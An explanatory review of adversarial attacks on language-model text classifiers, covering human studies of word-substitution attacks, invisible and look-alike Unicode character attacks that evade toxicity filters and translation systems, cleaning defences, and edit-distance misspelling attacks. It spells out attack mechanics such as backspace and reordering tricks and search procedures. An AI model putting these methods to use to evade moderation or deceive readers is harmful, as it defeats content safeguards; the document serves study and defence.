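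*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark, uses TextFooler for the opposite reason, because its changes are small. It tests 13 models that classify linked texts, such as research papers connected by citations, without any training on the collection being classified. Its main attack on the texts uses a large language model to rewrite them. Because the rewrites may not be "sufficiently imperceptible", the benchmark adds TextFooler as a test with stricter requirements.

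For models that receive the links and texts as a written prompt, the rewriting attack lowered accuracy by an average of 21% relative to accuracy on clean data, while TextFooler lowered it by only 2% to 3%. TextFooler's average reduction was less than 10% for each of the 13 models. Both attacks altered between 10% and 40% of the test texts.

These results do not establish that the models withstand synonyms but fail on rewritten text. The rewriting attack instructs a language model to produce text that no longer belongs to its original class. If the language model succeeds, the paper's correct label changes, and a classifier that assigns a different label may be right. For TextFooler, Zhang and colleagues tuned the replacements against a small text encoder, then gave the same altered texts to all 13 models. They attribute the attack's weak effect to replacements that work mainly on that encoder.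 An attack aimed directly at each model could do more damage.

Zhang and colleagues also chose TextFooler as the subtle option based on the wording of its replacements rather than on readers' judgements. They ran the attack from the TextAttack library, where its default minimum for word similarity is 0.5. Morris and colleagues had raised that minimum to 0.9 after asking readers.

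## A survey of 378 readers on nine word-substitution attacks

Most human tests of word-substitution attacks have covered one or two attacks and used a handful of judges. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, by Salijona Dyrmishi, Salah Ghamizi and Maxime Cordy of the University of Luxembourg, reports a survey of 378 people on nine attacks, including TextFooler. Readers gave the correct label to 72% of the altered texts and suspected a computer of altering 60% of them. Both figures need correcting because the readers also mislabelled or suspected some unaltered texts.

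### Why earlier tests seemed too small

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that each introduced an attack and counted the people who had judged its output. Three papers used no human judges, and two didn't give a number. Eight used between two and six people, and the genetic attack paper used 20. The only large test, of the TextBugger attack, had 297 people, but it assessed the naturalness of single words rather than sentences. Only three of the 15 papers tested whether a text looked suspicious.

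The list also gives ten participants for the 2020 re-test by Morris and colleagues, but ten was the number of judgements per text, so the test probably involved more people.

### What the readers saw

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the nine attacks with default settings against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentiment datasets IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes (called MR above). The attacks produced 25,283 successful altered texts. From these, they drew a pool of 3,168 texts of at most 50 words and grouped them by the share of words altered, in steps of 5% up to 40%.

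They recruited 178 readers through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and 200 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 378, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited working proficiency. The questionnaire told them that a program had altered some texts "by replacing some words with others", but did not mention synonyms. It had three parts:

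1. Readers saw ten texts one at a time, five altered and five original, and never two versions of the same text. They labelled each as positive or negative, said whether it respected grammar rules and rated how clear its meaning was. Then they decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they chose the computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. Readers saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and picked exactly that many.
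3. Readers saw the same four texts beside their originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors and preserved the meaning.

In the first part of the survey, as in ordinary reading, readers had no original to compare the text with. They were still more alert than usual. They answered questions about grammar and clarity first, so they had already looked for faults when they decided whether a computer had altered the text.

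### Results by attack

The attacks find replacement words in three ways. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take them from a masked language model. FGA (a faster version of the genetic attack), IGA and PSO evolve a population of altered texts. TextFooler, PWWS and an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues use a greedy search.

| Attack | Judges in its own paper | Correct label | Suspicion rate | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
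|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 3 | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 5 | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 3 | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 3 | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| FGA | 0 | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 0 | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| PWWS | 6 | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| Kuleshov | 5 | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 2 | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
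| All altered texts | | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | | 88.78% | 21.43% | 3.44 | |

An attack could do well on naturalness and badly on validity, or the reverse. BAE and CLARE aroused less suspicion than most attacks, but readers labelled their texts little better than chance. This fits the way masked language models choose words, which is by context rather than meaning. Readers suspected more than 60% of TextFooler's texts, but labelled them about as accurately as the originals (the difference was not statistically significant).

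FGA did well on both counts, but it had an advantage. FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of a text's words, while the other attacks could change up to 40%, and readers grew more suspicious as the share of changed words rose. The cap can't fully explain FGA's results, though, since IGA had the same cap and a suspicion rate of 59.1%.

The survey also contained a larger share of heavily altered texts than an attack would normally produce. In the first part, over a quarter of the answers about altered texts concerned texts with 35% to 40% of their words changed, and for TextFooler the share was a third. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler changed an average of 16% of the words in short Yelp reviews. The suspicion rates in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be for the attacks' typical output.

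The default settings also matter because they let small losses in sentence similarity add up. When Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler's sentence filter compare every version with the original text and kept the same limit, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. The survey's readers judged texts produced with the default settings, and a filter that worked as described might have rejected many of them.

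### How many texts really changed their label?

Readers gave the wrong label to 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the originals. The errors on the originals came from carelessness or from reviews that were hard to classify, so subtracting that rate leaves 16.9 percentage points that could be due to the attacks.

Simple subtraction is slightly too generous to the attacks. If an attack has truly reversed the sentiment of a text, a careless reader will sometimes pick the old label by mistake and make the text look valid. Let e be the error rate on originals and f the share of altered texts with reversed sentiment. The observed error rate is then

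e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f = 0.2814

With e = 0.1122, f comes to about 0.22. For BAE and CLARE it is about 0.43.

This calculation assumes that each altered text is clearly positive or clearly negative. Some may be so muddled that readers guessed. If every invalid text were muddled, readers would get half of them right by chance, so about 44% of the texts would have to be muddled to produce the same error rate. Having several readers judge each text could separate the two cases, because they would agree on a reversed text and split on a muddled one. But almost all the texts in the survey have only one judgement, as Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) point out in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*.

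### How well did readers spot altered texts?

Readers suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals, so they correctly accepted the other 78.57% of the originals. The average of the two success rates, called balanced accuracy, is the score that readers would get on an equal mix of altered and original texts:

(60.33 + 78.57) / 2 ≈ 69.5%

Guessing would give 50%. The result is almost identical to the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler in 2020, and the survey's figure for TextFooler alone is 70.0%. Figures for individual attacks range from 62.5% for FGA to 73.5% for PSO. On whether readers suspect that a text was altered, the survey mainly confirms the earlier re-test and extends it to eight more attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues presented their findings as a contrast to the optimistic conclusions of smaller studies, which is fair for the papers that introduced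 the attacks.

Another correction excludes the readers who would have suspected the original anyway. Among the rest, the alteration aroused suspicion about half the time ((60.33 − 21.43) / 78.57 = 49.5%).

Even so, readers' suspicion would be a poor way to find altered texts on a website where they are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reviews are altered. At the survey's rates, readers would suspect about 60 of the altered reviews and about 2,120 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, so fewer than 3% of the suspected reviews would be altered.

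Readers with professional language proficiency suspected that a computer had altered 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for readers with limited proficiency. Without a false-alarm rate for each group, the higher figure could mean either that readers with professional proficiency were better at detecting changes or that they were more inclined to suspect any text. All three groups labelled the texts about equally well.

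### Finding the altered words

In the texts they had called computer-altered, readers marked 45.28% of the words the attack had changed. In the second part, where they knew how many words had been changed, they found 52.38%.

Knowing how many words were altered probably helped readers more than it appears from these figures. The 45.28% leaves out every altered text that readers took for human writing, where they marked nothing. Counting those texts as zero lowers the share to roughly 27%. But part of the 52.38% is luck. The attacks had changed roughly a quarter of the words in the second part's texts, so a reader who picked the required number of words at random would find about a quarter of the altered ones. Readers did about twice as well as that.

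### Clarity and grammar

The less clear readers found an altered text, the more likely they were to suspect it had been altered. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those rated "barely clear", 56.7% of those rated "almost clear" and 25.5% of those rated "very clear". The last figure is not far above the false-alarm rate for originals. But the same reader gave both answers within moments, so a general feeling that something was off could have both lowered the clarity rating and raised suspicion.

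Dyrmishi and colleagues also concluded that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious, but their figures seem to show the opposite. The questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?" Readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts they marked "yes", 73.0% of those they marked "no" and 63.6% of those they were not sure about. Taken literally, these answers mean that readers were much more suspicious of texts they thought broke the rules. The paper's conclusion follows only if "yes" means that the text contained errors.

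Three other results suggest that someone reversed the answers during the analysis:

- **Added errors.** CLARE supposedly had the most texts with errors in the first part (53.8%), but the fewest with added errors when readers could see the originals (16.4%). BERT-Attack had the fewest in the first part (23.7%) and the most in the third (55.4%). Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is −0.91.
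- **Clarity.** The attacks with supposedly more errors tended to produce clearer texts, with a correlation of 0.67.
- **Number of changes.** Readers supposedly reported fewer errors as the attacks changed more words, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more.

All three make sense if "yes" meant that the text followed the rules. The 38.9% that the paper reports as the share of altered texts with errors would then be the share that readers found grammatical. Dyrmishi (2023) released the questionnaire answers in *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*, so other researchers can check the coding. Dyrmishi repeated the original conclusion in a later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, but the survey provides little support for it.

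In a comparison that does not depend on this coding, readers saw the altered texts beside the originals and said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new grammar errors. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of them. An attack that uses LanguageTool as its grammar constraint will therefore let through many sentences that readers consider ungrammatical.

Correct grammar doesn't guarantee a natural text either. Fazla and colleagues examined the nonsensical outputs of BeamAttack and found that some had broken structure, while others were grammatical but absurd because one noun had replaced another.

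### Can people choose better words?

The results might be poor because the attack programs are crude. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) by having people carry out the attack. They gave 43 crowd workers IMDB reviews and a web page connected to a RoBERTa classifier. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and after each change they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed. Colours marked the words that most influenced its prediction.

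The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of the reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, and on 49% when they had to preserve both. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowd workers.

A separate group of readers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the reviews. The people who altered the reviews had been told to preserve the meaning, but only 58% of their successful versions kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for both BAE and PSO.

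One review complained about famous actors appearing in "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles" to "amazes", and the classifier switched to "positive". TextFooler got the same result by changing only "dullest" to "neatest". This reverses the sentence's meaning, but readers still rated the review as very negative because the rest of it was full of complaints.

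This example helps explain why BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of the reviews here, but only 55.4% of readers in the later survey gave its texts the correct label. BAE had changed an average of 4% of the words in full-length reviews, which left plenty of other evidence of the sentiment, whereas the survey's texts had at most 50 words. Mozes and colleagues also left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, which probably removed some of the unclear ones.

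The versions people wrote were not clearly more natural than the programs' versions. Among successful versions that kept their sentiment, those written by people scored on average 0.50 points lower for naturalness than the originals on a five-point scale, compared with 0.67 lower for TextFooler's and 0.20 lower for BAE's. None of the differences between people and programs was statistically significant. People needed far fewer queries per success, about 11 compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for PSO, but the figure for people excludes the queries used to colour the words.

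The experiment suggests that the task itself is hard. If a model classifies a review correctly, there may be no word substitution that changes the model's label and preserves readers' impression of the review, at least within the few attempts a person is willing to make.

### How the question changes the answer

Researchers have tested TextFooler and BAE on human readers in several studies. The results appear contradictory because the researchers asked different questions. They also used different datasets and classifiers, so small differences between the results mean little.

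| Study | What readers judged | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment of a whole review | 93% preserved | 82% preserved |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of a text of up to 50 words | 85.9% correct | 55.4% correct |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether each highlighted replacement preserved the meaning | About 4% of texts acceptable (estimate) | About 1% acceptable (estimate) |
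| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Human-written or computer-altered | 61.5% suspected (originals: 21.4%) | 50.6% suspected |
| Tonni and colleagues | Suspicion from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counted as suspected | 21% suspected (originals: 17%) | 35% suspected |

The estimates of 4% and 1% come from the strictest question. Hauser and colleagues argue that an evaluation should highlight the changes because readers of long texts otherwise overlook them. But highlighting also directs readers to differences that they might never have noticed and that may not affect the label.

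Context also affected the ratings. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. When Hauser and colleagues showed workers only the original word and its replacement, the workers rated PWWS's replacements 3.83 out of 7 on average for preserving the meaning. The average fell to 2.70 when workers saw the surrounding text, because a synonym for one sense of a word is often wrong for the sense used in the sentence.

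In a first trial, many of the workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because they had judged whether both words fitted the same context. Hauser and colleagues then added an example and a note that the question was about meaning.

### Scales and warnings

Readers who are unsure must still choose an answer to a yes-or-no question about suspicion. Tonni and colleagues instead had crowd workers rate film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The altered sentences came from four attacks, three of which replace words. They averaged 2.42, and the originals averaged 2.05.

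Comparing these ratings with the survey requires deciding which ones count as suspicion. If only 4 and 5 count, workers suspected 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals. If everything except 1 counts, they suspected 71% of the altered sentences and 61% of the originals. Tonni and colleagues considered the second method closer to the survey's 60.33%. But it raises the false-alarm rate as much as the detection rate, so balanced accuracy is 55% under either method, far below the survey's 69.5%.

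It is unclear why the workers did so much worse. The survey's texts were more heavily altered, and its readers had just answered questions about grammar and clarity. Both may have made detection easier. The studies also differ in that TextFooler was more suspicious than BAE in the survey but less suspicious in the study with workers. Tonni and colleagues say they do not know why.

In a smaller experiment, they also tested the effect of warning workers, truthfully, that most of the sentences were computer-altered. The average rating across all sentences rose from 2.35 to 2.60. Suspicion rose more for the originals (from 2.05 to 2.42) than for the altered sentences (from 2.42 to 2.64), so the warning made workers more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. Similarly, in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers who knew that someone had attacked a scientific paper still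 struggled to find the paragraph where words had been replaced with synonyms.

A moderator who knows that attacks are common may therefore reject more unaltered posts as well as more altered ones. This would look like an improvement in a test that measured only how many altered posts the moderator caught.

### When the altered text seems more natural

The quality of the originals also affects the result. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an attack that keeps the first half of a text and has the language model GPT-2 write the rest. A substitute classifier steers GPT-2 towards wording that is likely to be mislabelled, so the attack never has to query the classifier it targets.

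Four people rated the naturalness of 50 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets on a five-point scale. They rated the altered texts slightly higher than the originals, at 4.11 against 3.93 for a dataset about sensitive company information and 3.87 against 3.64 for the other. Their accuracy in labelling the texts was only two or three percentage points lower for the altered texts than for the originals. According to Na and colleagues, the altered texts seemed more natural because many of the originals were informal, ungrammatical texts from the internet.

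The Q-faker result shows that an attack need not make a text look worse, but it doesn't overturn the survey. Q-faker writes new text instead of substituting words, the test used only four raters, and the differences in naturalness are about 0.2 points. The raters also gave the new texts about 3.8 out of 5 for preserving meaning, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. In a blog post, Dyrmishi acknowledges that the survey came before the surge in large language models, whose fluent output may arouse far less suspicion than the word substitutions the survey's readers saw.

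## Invisible and look-alike characters

An attacker can change a text's stored characters without changing how they look on screen, so the reader sees no substituted word to suspect. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues described four ways to do this and used them to cause errors in all eight language systems they tested. They called the changes imperceptible but did not test this on readers, and whether the changes are visible depends on the font, software and writing system.

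### Stored codes and drawn shapes

To display stored text, a program carries out any control characters, which are codes for instructions rather than letters, and then looks up the shape of each remaining character in a font. A tokenizer does neither and splits the stored codes more or less unchanged.

The two simplest kinds of change are inserting an invisible character, such as the zero-width space, and swapping a letter for a look-alike, such as a Cyrillic one.

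The third kind uses reordering controls, which set the direction of text in documents that mix English with right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic. An attacker can store characters in the wrong order and add controls that make them display in the right order. In one of the paper's examples, a line displayed as "Send money to account 1234" contained the digits 4321, and a translation program's French version gave the account number as 4321.

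The fourth kind uses deletion control characters such as backspace, which remove a neighbouring character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

Two examples in *Bad Characters* use the word "fool", one with a zero-width space inside it and the other with backspaces. The table shows both, along with the other two kinds of change.

| Change | Stored characters, in order | On the screen | What the tokenizer has to split |
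|---|---|---|---|
| None | f, o, o, l | fool | "fool" |
| Invisible character | f, o, zero-width space, o, l | fool | "fo" and "ol" with an extra character between them |
| Look-alike | f, Cyrillic о, o, l | fool | "f", a foreign letter and "ol" |
| Reordering | control, l, o, o, f, control | fool | "loof" between two controls |
| Deletion | f, o, v, backspace, J, backspace, o, l | fool | "fo", "v", "J" and "ol" with backspaces between them |

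The altered versions usually produce fragments or unknown tokens instead of the token for "fool". Some tokenizers discard control and zero-width characters before splitting. That repairs the word with the zero-width space but not the other three, because the Cyrillic letter, the reversed order and the decoy letters "v" and "J" remain.

The backspaces and the zero-width space leave the original four letters in order, so they count as zero-word perturbations in the strict sense. The reordering and the look-alike count only in the broad sense.

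### The search and its budget

Boucher and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send any number of texts to a system and receives its output, usually with scores. For a classifier f, a text x and an alteration p, the attacker wants

f(p(x)) ≠ f(x), with dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b

where b is the budget. The budget counts injections rather than characters. One invisible character or one look-alike uses up one unit, but so does a deletion, which takes two characters (the decoy and the backspace), and a reordering, which takes ten. Five reorderings can therefore add fifty characters to a text. Boucher and colleagues were not worried by this, since by their reasoning the screen looks the same however many there are.

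The search method is differential evolution, which needs no gradients. Each candidate is a list of numbers that determine where the injections go and which characters they use. The program starts with 32 random candidates. To improve one of them, it picks three others, u, v and w, and replaces some of the candidate's numbers with u + F × (v − w), where F is a fixed weight. For example, if u, v and w place an injection at positions 12, 20 and 14, and F is 0.5, the new position is 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 15. The program keeps the new version if it does at least as much harm as the old one. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, or about 350 queries per text.

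### What up to five injections did

Three of the eight systems translate text, and five assign labels. On 250 toxic comments, look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions lowered the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Google's Perspective, which websites use to moderate comments, was also vulnerable in a test on 50 comments. In one example, five deletions lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%.

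For every kind of change that had any effect, more injections did more damage. Boucher and colleagues concluded that one injection could reduce performance significantly and that three could break most of the systems. One injection removed much of the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With ten injections, the attacks on this classifier succeeded about as often as five earlier attacks that make visible changes, including the genetic attack and PWWS.

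In targeted attacks with five injections, the highest success rate against RoBERTa was 80.0%. This overstates the attack's success, because the attacker aimed at each of the three labels in turn, including the one the classifier already gave before any change. Excluding that third of the targets, the success rate was about 70%. When the classifier returned only the label, without scores, the highest rate was barely lower, at 79.6%. Against a DistilBERT classifier that sorts messages into six emotions, the highest rate was 79.2%, or about 75% after the same correction.

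Invisible characters had no effect on three of the systems: IBM's toxicity classifier, the emotion classifier and a BERT model that labels names in a text. Boucher and colleagues thought the tokenizers most likely ignored these characters. This fits how BERT's tokenizer works, and it also explains why the other three kinds of change still worked. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps invisible characters. When *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* tested it on 130 of them, every one added at least one token and 95 added four.

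The search also finds the words that matter to the classifier's decision. In *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), the attack on a BERT classifier that checks claims against evidence often altered names and main verbs.

### Newer measurements on Laya

More recent figures come from Khan and P's November 2026 paper on Laya, which uses ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT. Each question had 3 to 12 options, so Laya worked as a classifier whose labels changed from task to task. Khan and P applied each alteration to all 566 texts, without running a search, and counted how many correct answers the model lost. The table gives the results for a version they fine-tuned themselves, which answered 87.1% of the unaltered items correctly.

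| Alteration | Right answers lost | Usual appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% | Unchanged |
| Full-width letters | 71% | Visibly wider |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% | Nearly unchanged |
| Variation selector after 30% of characters | 54% | Unchanged |
| Soft hyphen after 30% of characters | 41.0% | Unchanged except at line breaks |
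| Zero-width space after 30% of characters | 36.5% | Unchanged |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7% | Nearly unchanged |
| Combining accents | 12.4% | Visible marks |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 11.8% | Nearly unchanged |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% | Can reverse the text |

A variation selector is an invisible character that specifies a particular form of the character before it. A soft hyphen marks a place where a word may break.

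The 72% loss leaves accuracy only slightly better than chance. Given the number of options per item, random guessing would have lost about 78% of the right answers.

The review "The doctor is a joy to watch." shows why the losses rise with the number of tokens. It has 29 characters and needs about eight tokens. With a zero-width space after every character, no two letters are adjacent, so no token longer than one letter can match. A tokenizer that keeps the invisible characters then produces more than fifty tokens, and the only one that is a word from the model's training data is "a". A Cyrillic look-alike also breaks up its word, but it replaces a letter instead of adding a character, which is probably why look-alikes do less damage than zero-width spaces at the same 30% rate.

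Broken words may be only part of the explanation. Laya accepts at most 512 tokens, so the extra tokens could also push the end of a longer text past that limit. Khan and P did not separate the two effects.

Khan and P's results for the right-to-left override differ from those of Boucher and colleagues, whose reordering attacks did serious damage, because the two tests did different things. Boucher and colleagues scrambled the stored letters and used control characters to make the text look normal on screen. In Khan and P's test the tokens hardly changed, so the letters must have stayed in their stored order. An override placed in front of such a text makes the screen show it backwards, while the model receives the same words as before. This confuses the reader without affecting the classifier, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants.

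### Does the text really look the same?

Boucher and colleagues counted a change as imperceptible if standard software displays the text identically, or if an average reader using common fonts wouldn't notice the difference. They didn't test the second condition with readers. They relied on reasonable technical sources instead, identifying invisible characters by looking at a single font, GNU Unifont, and taking look-alikes from a list that the Unicode Consortium publishes.

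The assumption holds up well for many invisible characters. The provenance study, which aims to hide marks in documents, found 130 characters that passed its display tests, though some may be visible in certain browsers or editors. The researchers rejected the right-to-left override because it changes the layout. Nine other characters that affect text direction passed, but the researchers left them out of their marks as a precaution.

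Look-alike characters vary much more than invisible ones in how noticeable they are. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to alter homework questions so that students could read them but chatbots would get them wrong. Their candidate replacements for the digit 7 ranged from easily readable to plainly different, and they had to search by hand for characters that people could read but the chatbots would not recognize.

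Requiring text to stay legible is weaker than requiring it to look unchanged, since a reader can recognise a 7 and still notice that it looks odd. Alexander and colleagues described the results as not noticeable to human eyes, but they didn't check this with any students. They also found that chatbots could often recover the original characters from ordinary look-alikes, apparently because the textbook question was in their training data. A classifier that only has to choose a label may not benefit in the same way.

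The availability and visibility of these characters depend partly on the text's script. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied look-alikes and invisible characters in 40 language varieties. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek share many letter shapes, so an attacker has many look-alikes to choose from in English. Look-alikes for Bengali letters come largely from Tirhuta, a related script that readers' fonts often lack, so a device may show an empty box or a letter from a font that doesn't match. In Arabic, two invisible characters stayed invisible with some combinations of font and display software, but both became visible with another. The paper compared images by computer and did not test human readers.

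Some of the alterations Khan and P list are visible, although they wrote that a reader can't see any of the edits. Full-width letters are wider than normal ones, and anyone who looks can see an accent over an English word. The altered text may well stay readable and keep its label, but the 71% loss from full-width letters is not evidence about attacks that look identical to the original text.

### The exact codes have to survive

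Unlike word substitution, an attack that uses invisible or look-alike characters requires the altered character codes to reach the classifier unchanged. It fails if someone retypes the text or a program cleans it on the way. The text must also display as the attacker expects on the recipient's device, which the attacker doesn't control.

Ordinary websites don't seem to remove many invisible characters. In the provenance study, all 130 invisible characters survived in posts and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub and could be recovered by copying and pasting. Of six published procedures for cleaning language-model training data, five removed none of the characters and one removed seven.

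PDF files were a much bigger obstacle. Only 20 of the 130 characters remained both invisible and recoverable with one font, and only 2 with another. Copying text out of the PDF preserved all 20 in some viewers, 6 in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox.

Nemecek and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that copying and pasting removes every zero-width character, though they acknowledge that some tools keep them. The tests on actual websites suggest that the characters often survive. Look-alikes are even more likely to survive, because a clipboard would not normally drop visible letters. Deletion controls are the least practical of the four kinds. Most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker generally has to submit the codes directly to the model.

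Criminals used such characters before researchers studied them as attacks on language models. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), which tested 24 zero-width characters shortly before *Bad Characters* appeared, the security company Avanan discovered a phishing campaign against Office 365 in late 2018. The attackers had put zero-width characters in the middle of malicious web addresses, and Microsoft's filters missed the addresses. The attack depended on the filter failing to recognise the address and the recipient seeing nothing strange about it.

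### Cleaning the text

An operator who controls what happens before tokenization can undo most of these changes, but no single step handles all four kinds.

Unicode normalisation converts different codes for the same character to a common form. Its stronger version, NFKC, also replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. Nemecek and colleagues found that NFKC removed 96% of such variants but left 93% of the look-alikes from other scripts, because a Cyrillic а is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. In the tests on Laya, NFKC would have converted the full-width letters and left the Cyrillic ones. It also removes some distinctions that matter, for instance by turning 10² into 102.

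Deleting invisible characters is easy and stops the zero-width attack, but deleting backspaces or reordering controls can make matters worse. If a program strips the backspaces from "fool" in the table, the decoy letters stay and the classifier gets "fovJol". If it strips the reordering controls, the classifier gets "loof". Boucher and colleagues therefore recommend applying these controls first, so that the stored text matches the display, or at least warning the operator that the text contains them.

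Some languages need the characters that such a filter removes. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control how letters connect in Arabic script and in many scripts of South and South-East Asia. Persian, for example, uses the non-joiner to keep a verb's prefix visually separate from its stem, so a filter that deletes it changes the spelling of ordinary Persian text.

Rejecting every text that contains an unusual character would cause false alarms in English too. Nemecek and colleagues cite a case from April 2025, when the education company Rumi noticed that answers from two OpenAI models contained narrow no-break spaces, which look like ordinary spaces and survive pasting into Google Docs. OpenAI said they were a side effect of training, so a person who pasted such an answer into a form would have looked like an attacker without altering the text.

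Look-alikes are the hardest to clean up. One approach converts each look-alike to a standard character using the Unicode Consortium's hand-maintained list, which is sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts. The conversion would also corrupt ordinary Russian text by replacing some letters of a word with Latin ones and leaving the others in Cyrillic. Khan and P avoided this by converting Cyrillic letters only inside Latin-script words.

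Another approach is to flag words that mix scripts. This catches "dоctor" with one Cyrillic letter but misses "соре", which is all Cyrillic and looks like the English word "cope". It can also flag a harmless Russian compound such as "USB-кабель" (USB cable).

Combining these steps works much better. Khan and P built a cleaner that normalises the text, removes control and format characters, variation selectors and stray accents, and converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. Without cleaning, twelve Unicode tricks eliminated an average of 34.9% of correct answers. The cleaner reduced this loss to 1.5%, with no measurable change in accuracy on unaltered texts. A narrower cleaner, which handled only zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes, reduced it only to 23.7%.

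The 1.5% is a best case, because Khan and P knew the list of attacks when they wrote the broader cleaner. The list also contained no backspaces and apparently no scrambled letters, so the result doesn't show that the cleaner would stop all four kinds of change in *Bad Characters*. Only 120 of the 566 texts were in languages other than English, too few to establish how much harm the cleaner does in any one language. Yoruba has accented letters that Unicode can represent only as a letter plus a separate accent, and a cleaner that strips accents after Latin letters would remove the marks that show tone.

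### Reading the picture instead

Boucher and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no list of suspicious characters. A program draws the text as an image, converts the image back into text with optical character recognition, and passes the result to the original model. This removes any characters that leave no mark in the image.

In a test on altered sentences from one of the translation experiments, 500 for each kind of change, character-recognition software stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used look-alikes. Some look-alikes got through because the software misread them more often than normal letters.

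The software also misread some unaltered text, and the quality score of ordinary translations fell by 6.2%. Conditions were favourable, because the researchers had trained the software on the font they used to draw the images. An operator who receives text in many languages would need a font that covers all their scripts, software that can read them, and extra computation for every message, including the great majority that nobody has altered.

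## Misspellings limited by edit distance

A misspelling is visible on screen, unlike a zero-width space, so attacks that misspell words try to make few changes, usually measured by edit distance. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced Charmer, an attack that fooled a BERT news classifier on 98.5% of texts with an average of fewer than four edits. Such attacks matter less in practice if a spelling corrector can undo the edits before the text reaches the classifier.

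### Counting edits

Edit distance counts single-character insertions, deletions and replacements. "Hello" is one edit away from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and two away from "Haloo". To compute the distance d between texts S and S′, a program compares them from the left. If one text is empty, d is the length of the other. If the first characters match, the program drops both and continues. If they differ, it takes the cheapest of three options:

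d(S, S′) = 1 + min{ d(S⁻, S′), d(S, S′⁻), d(S⁻, S′⁻) }

Here S⁻ is S without its first character, and the options correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. Changing "Hello" to "Haloo" takes two edits, replacing "e" with "a" and the second "l" with "o". Swapping two neighbouring letters also takes two edits, so "doctro" is at distance 2 from "doctor" even though a typist makes only one mistake.

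A classifier f is k-robust at a text S if it gives the same label to every text within k edits:

f(S′) = f(S) for all S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ k

Trying every text within the edit limit quickly becomes impossible. A text of 100 characters has 201 places for an edit, made up of the characters themselves and the 101 gaps before, between and after them. With an alphabet of 96 characters, an attacker can put any of the 96 in each place, or replace an existing character with nothing to delete it. This gives at most 97 × 201 = 19,497 single edits. For two edits, the same reasoning gives at most about 384 million.

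### How Charmer searches

Charmer has score-only access and makes one edit at a time:

1. It puts a space in each of the 201 places in turn, or deletes the character if it is already a space. Each time, it subtracts the score of the correct label from the highest score of any wrong label.
2. It keeps the 20 places where this difference is largest.
3. It tries every character, and deletion, in those places. This takes 20 × 97 = 1,940 versions instead of 19,497.
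4. It keeps the version with the largest difference. If the label has not changed, it starts again from that version, up to a maximum of 10 edits, or 20 for news items.

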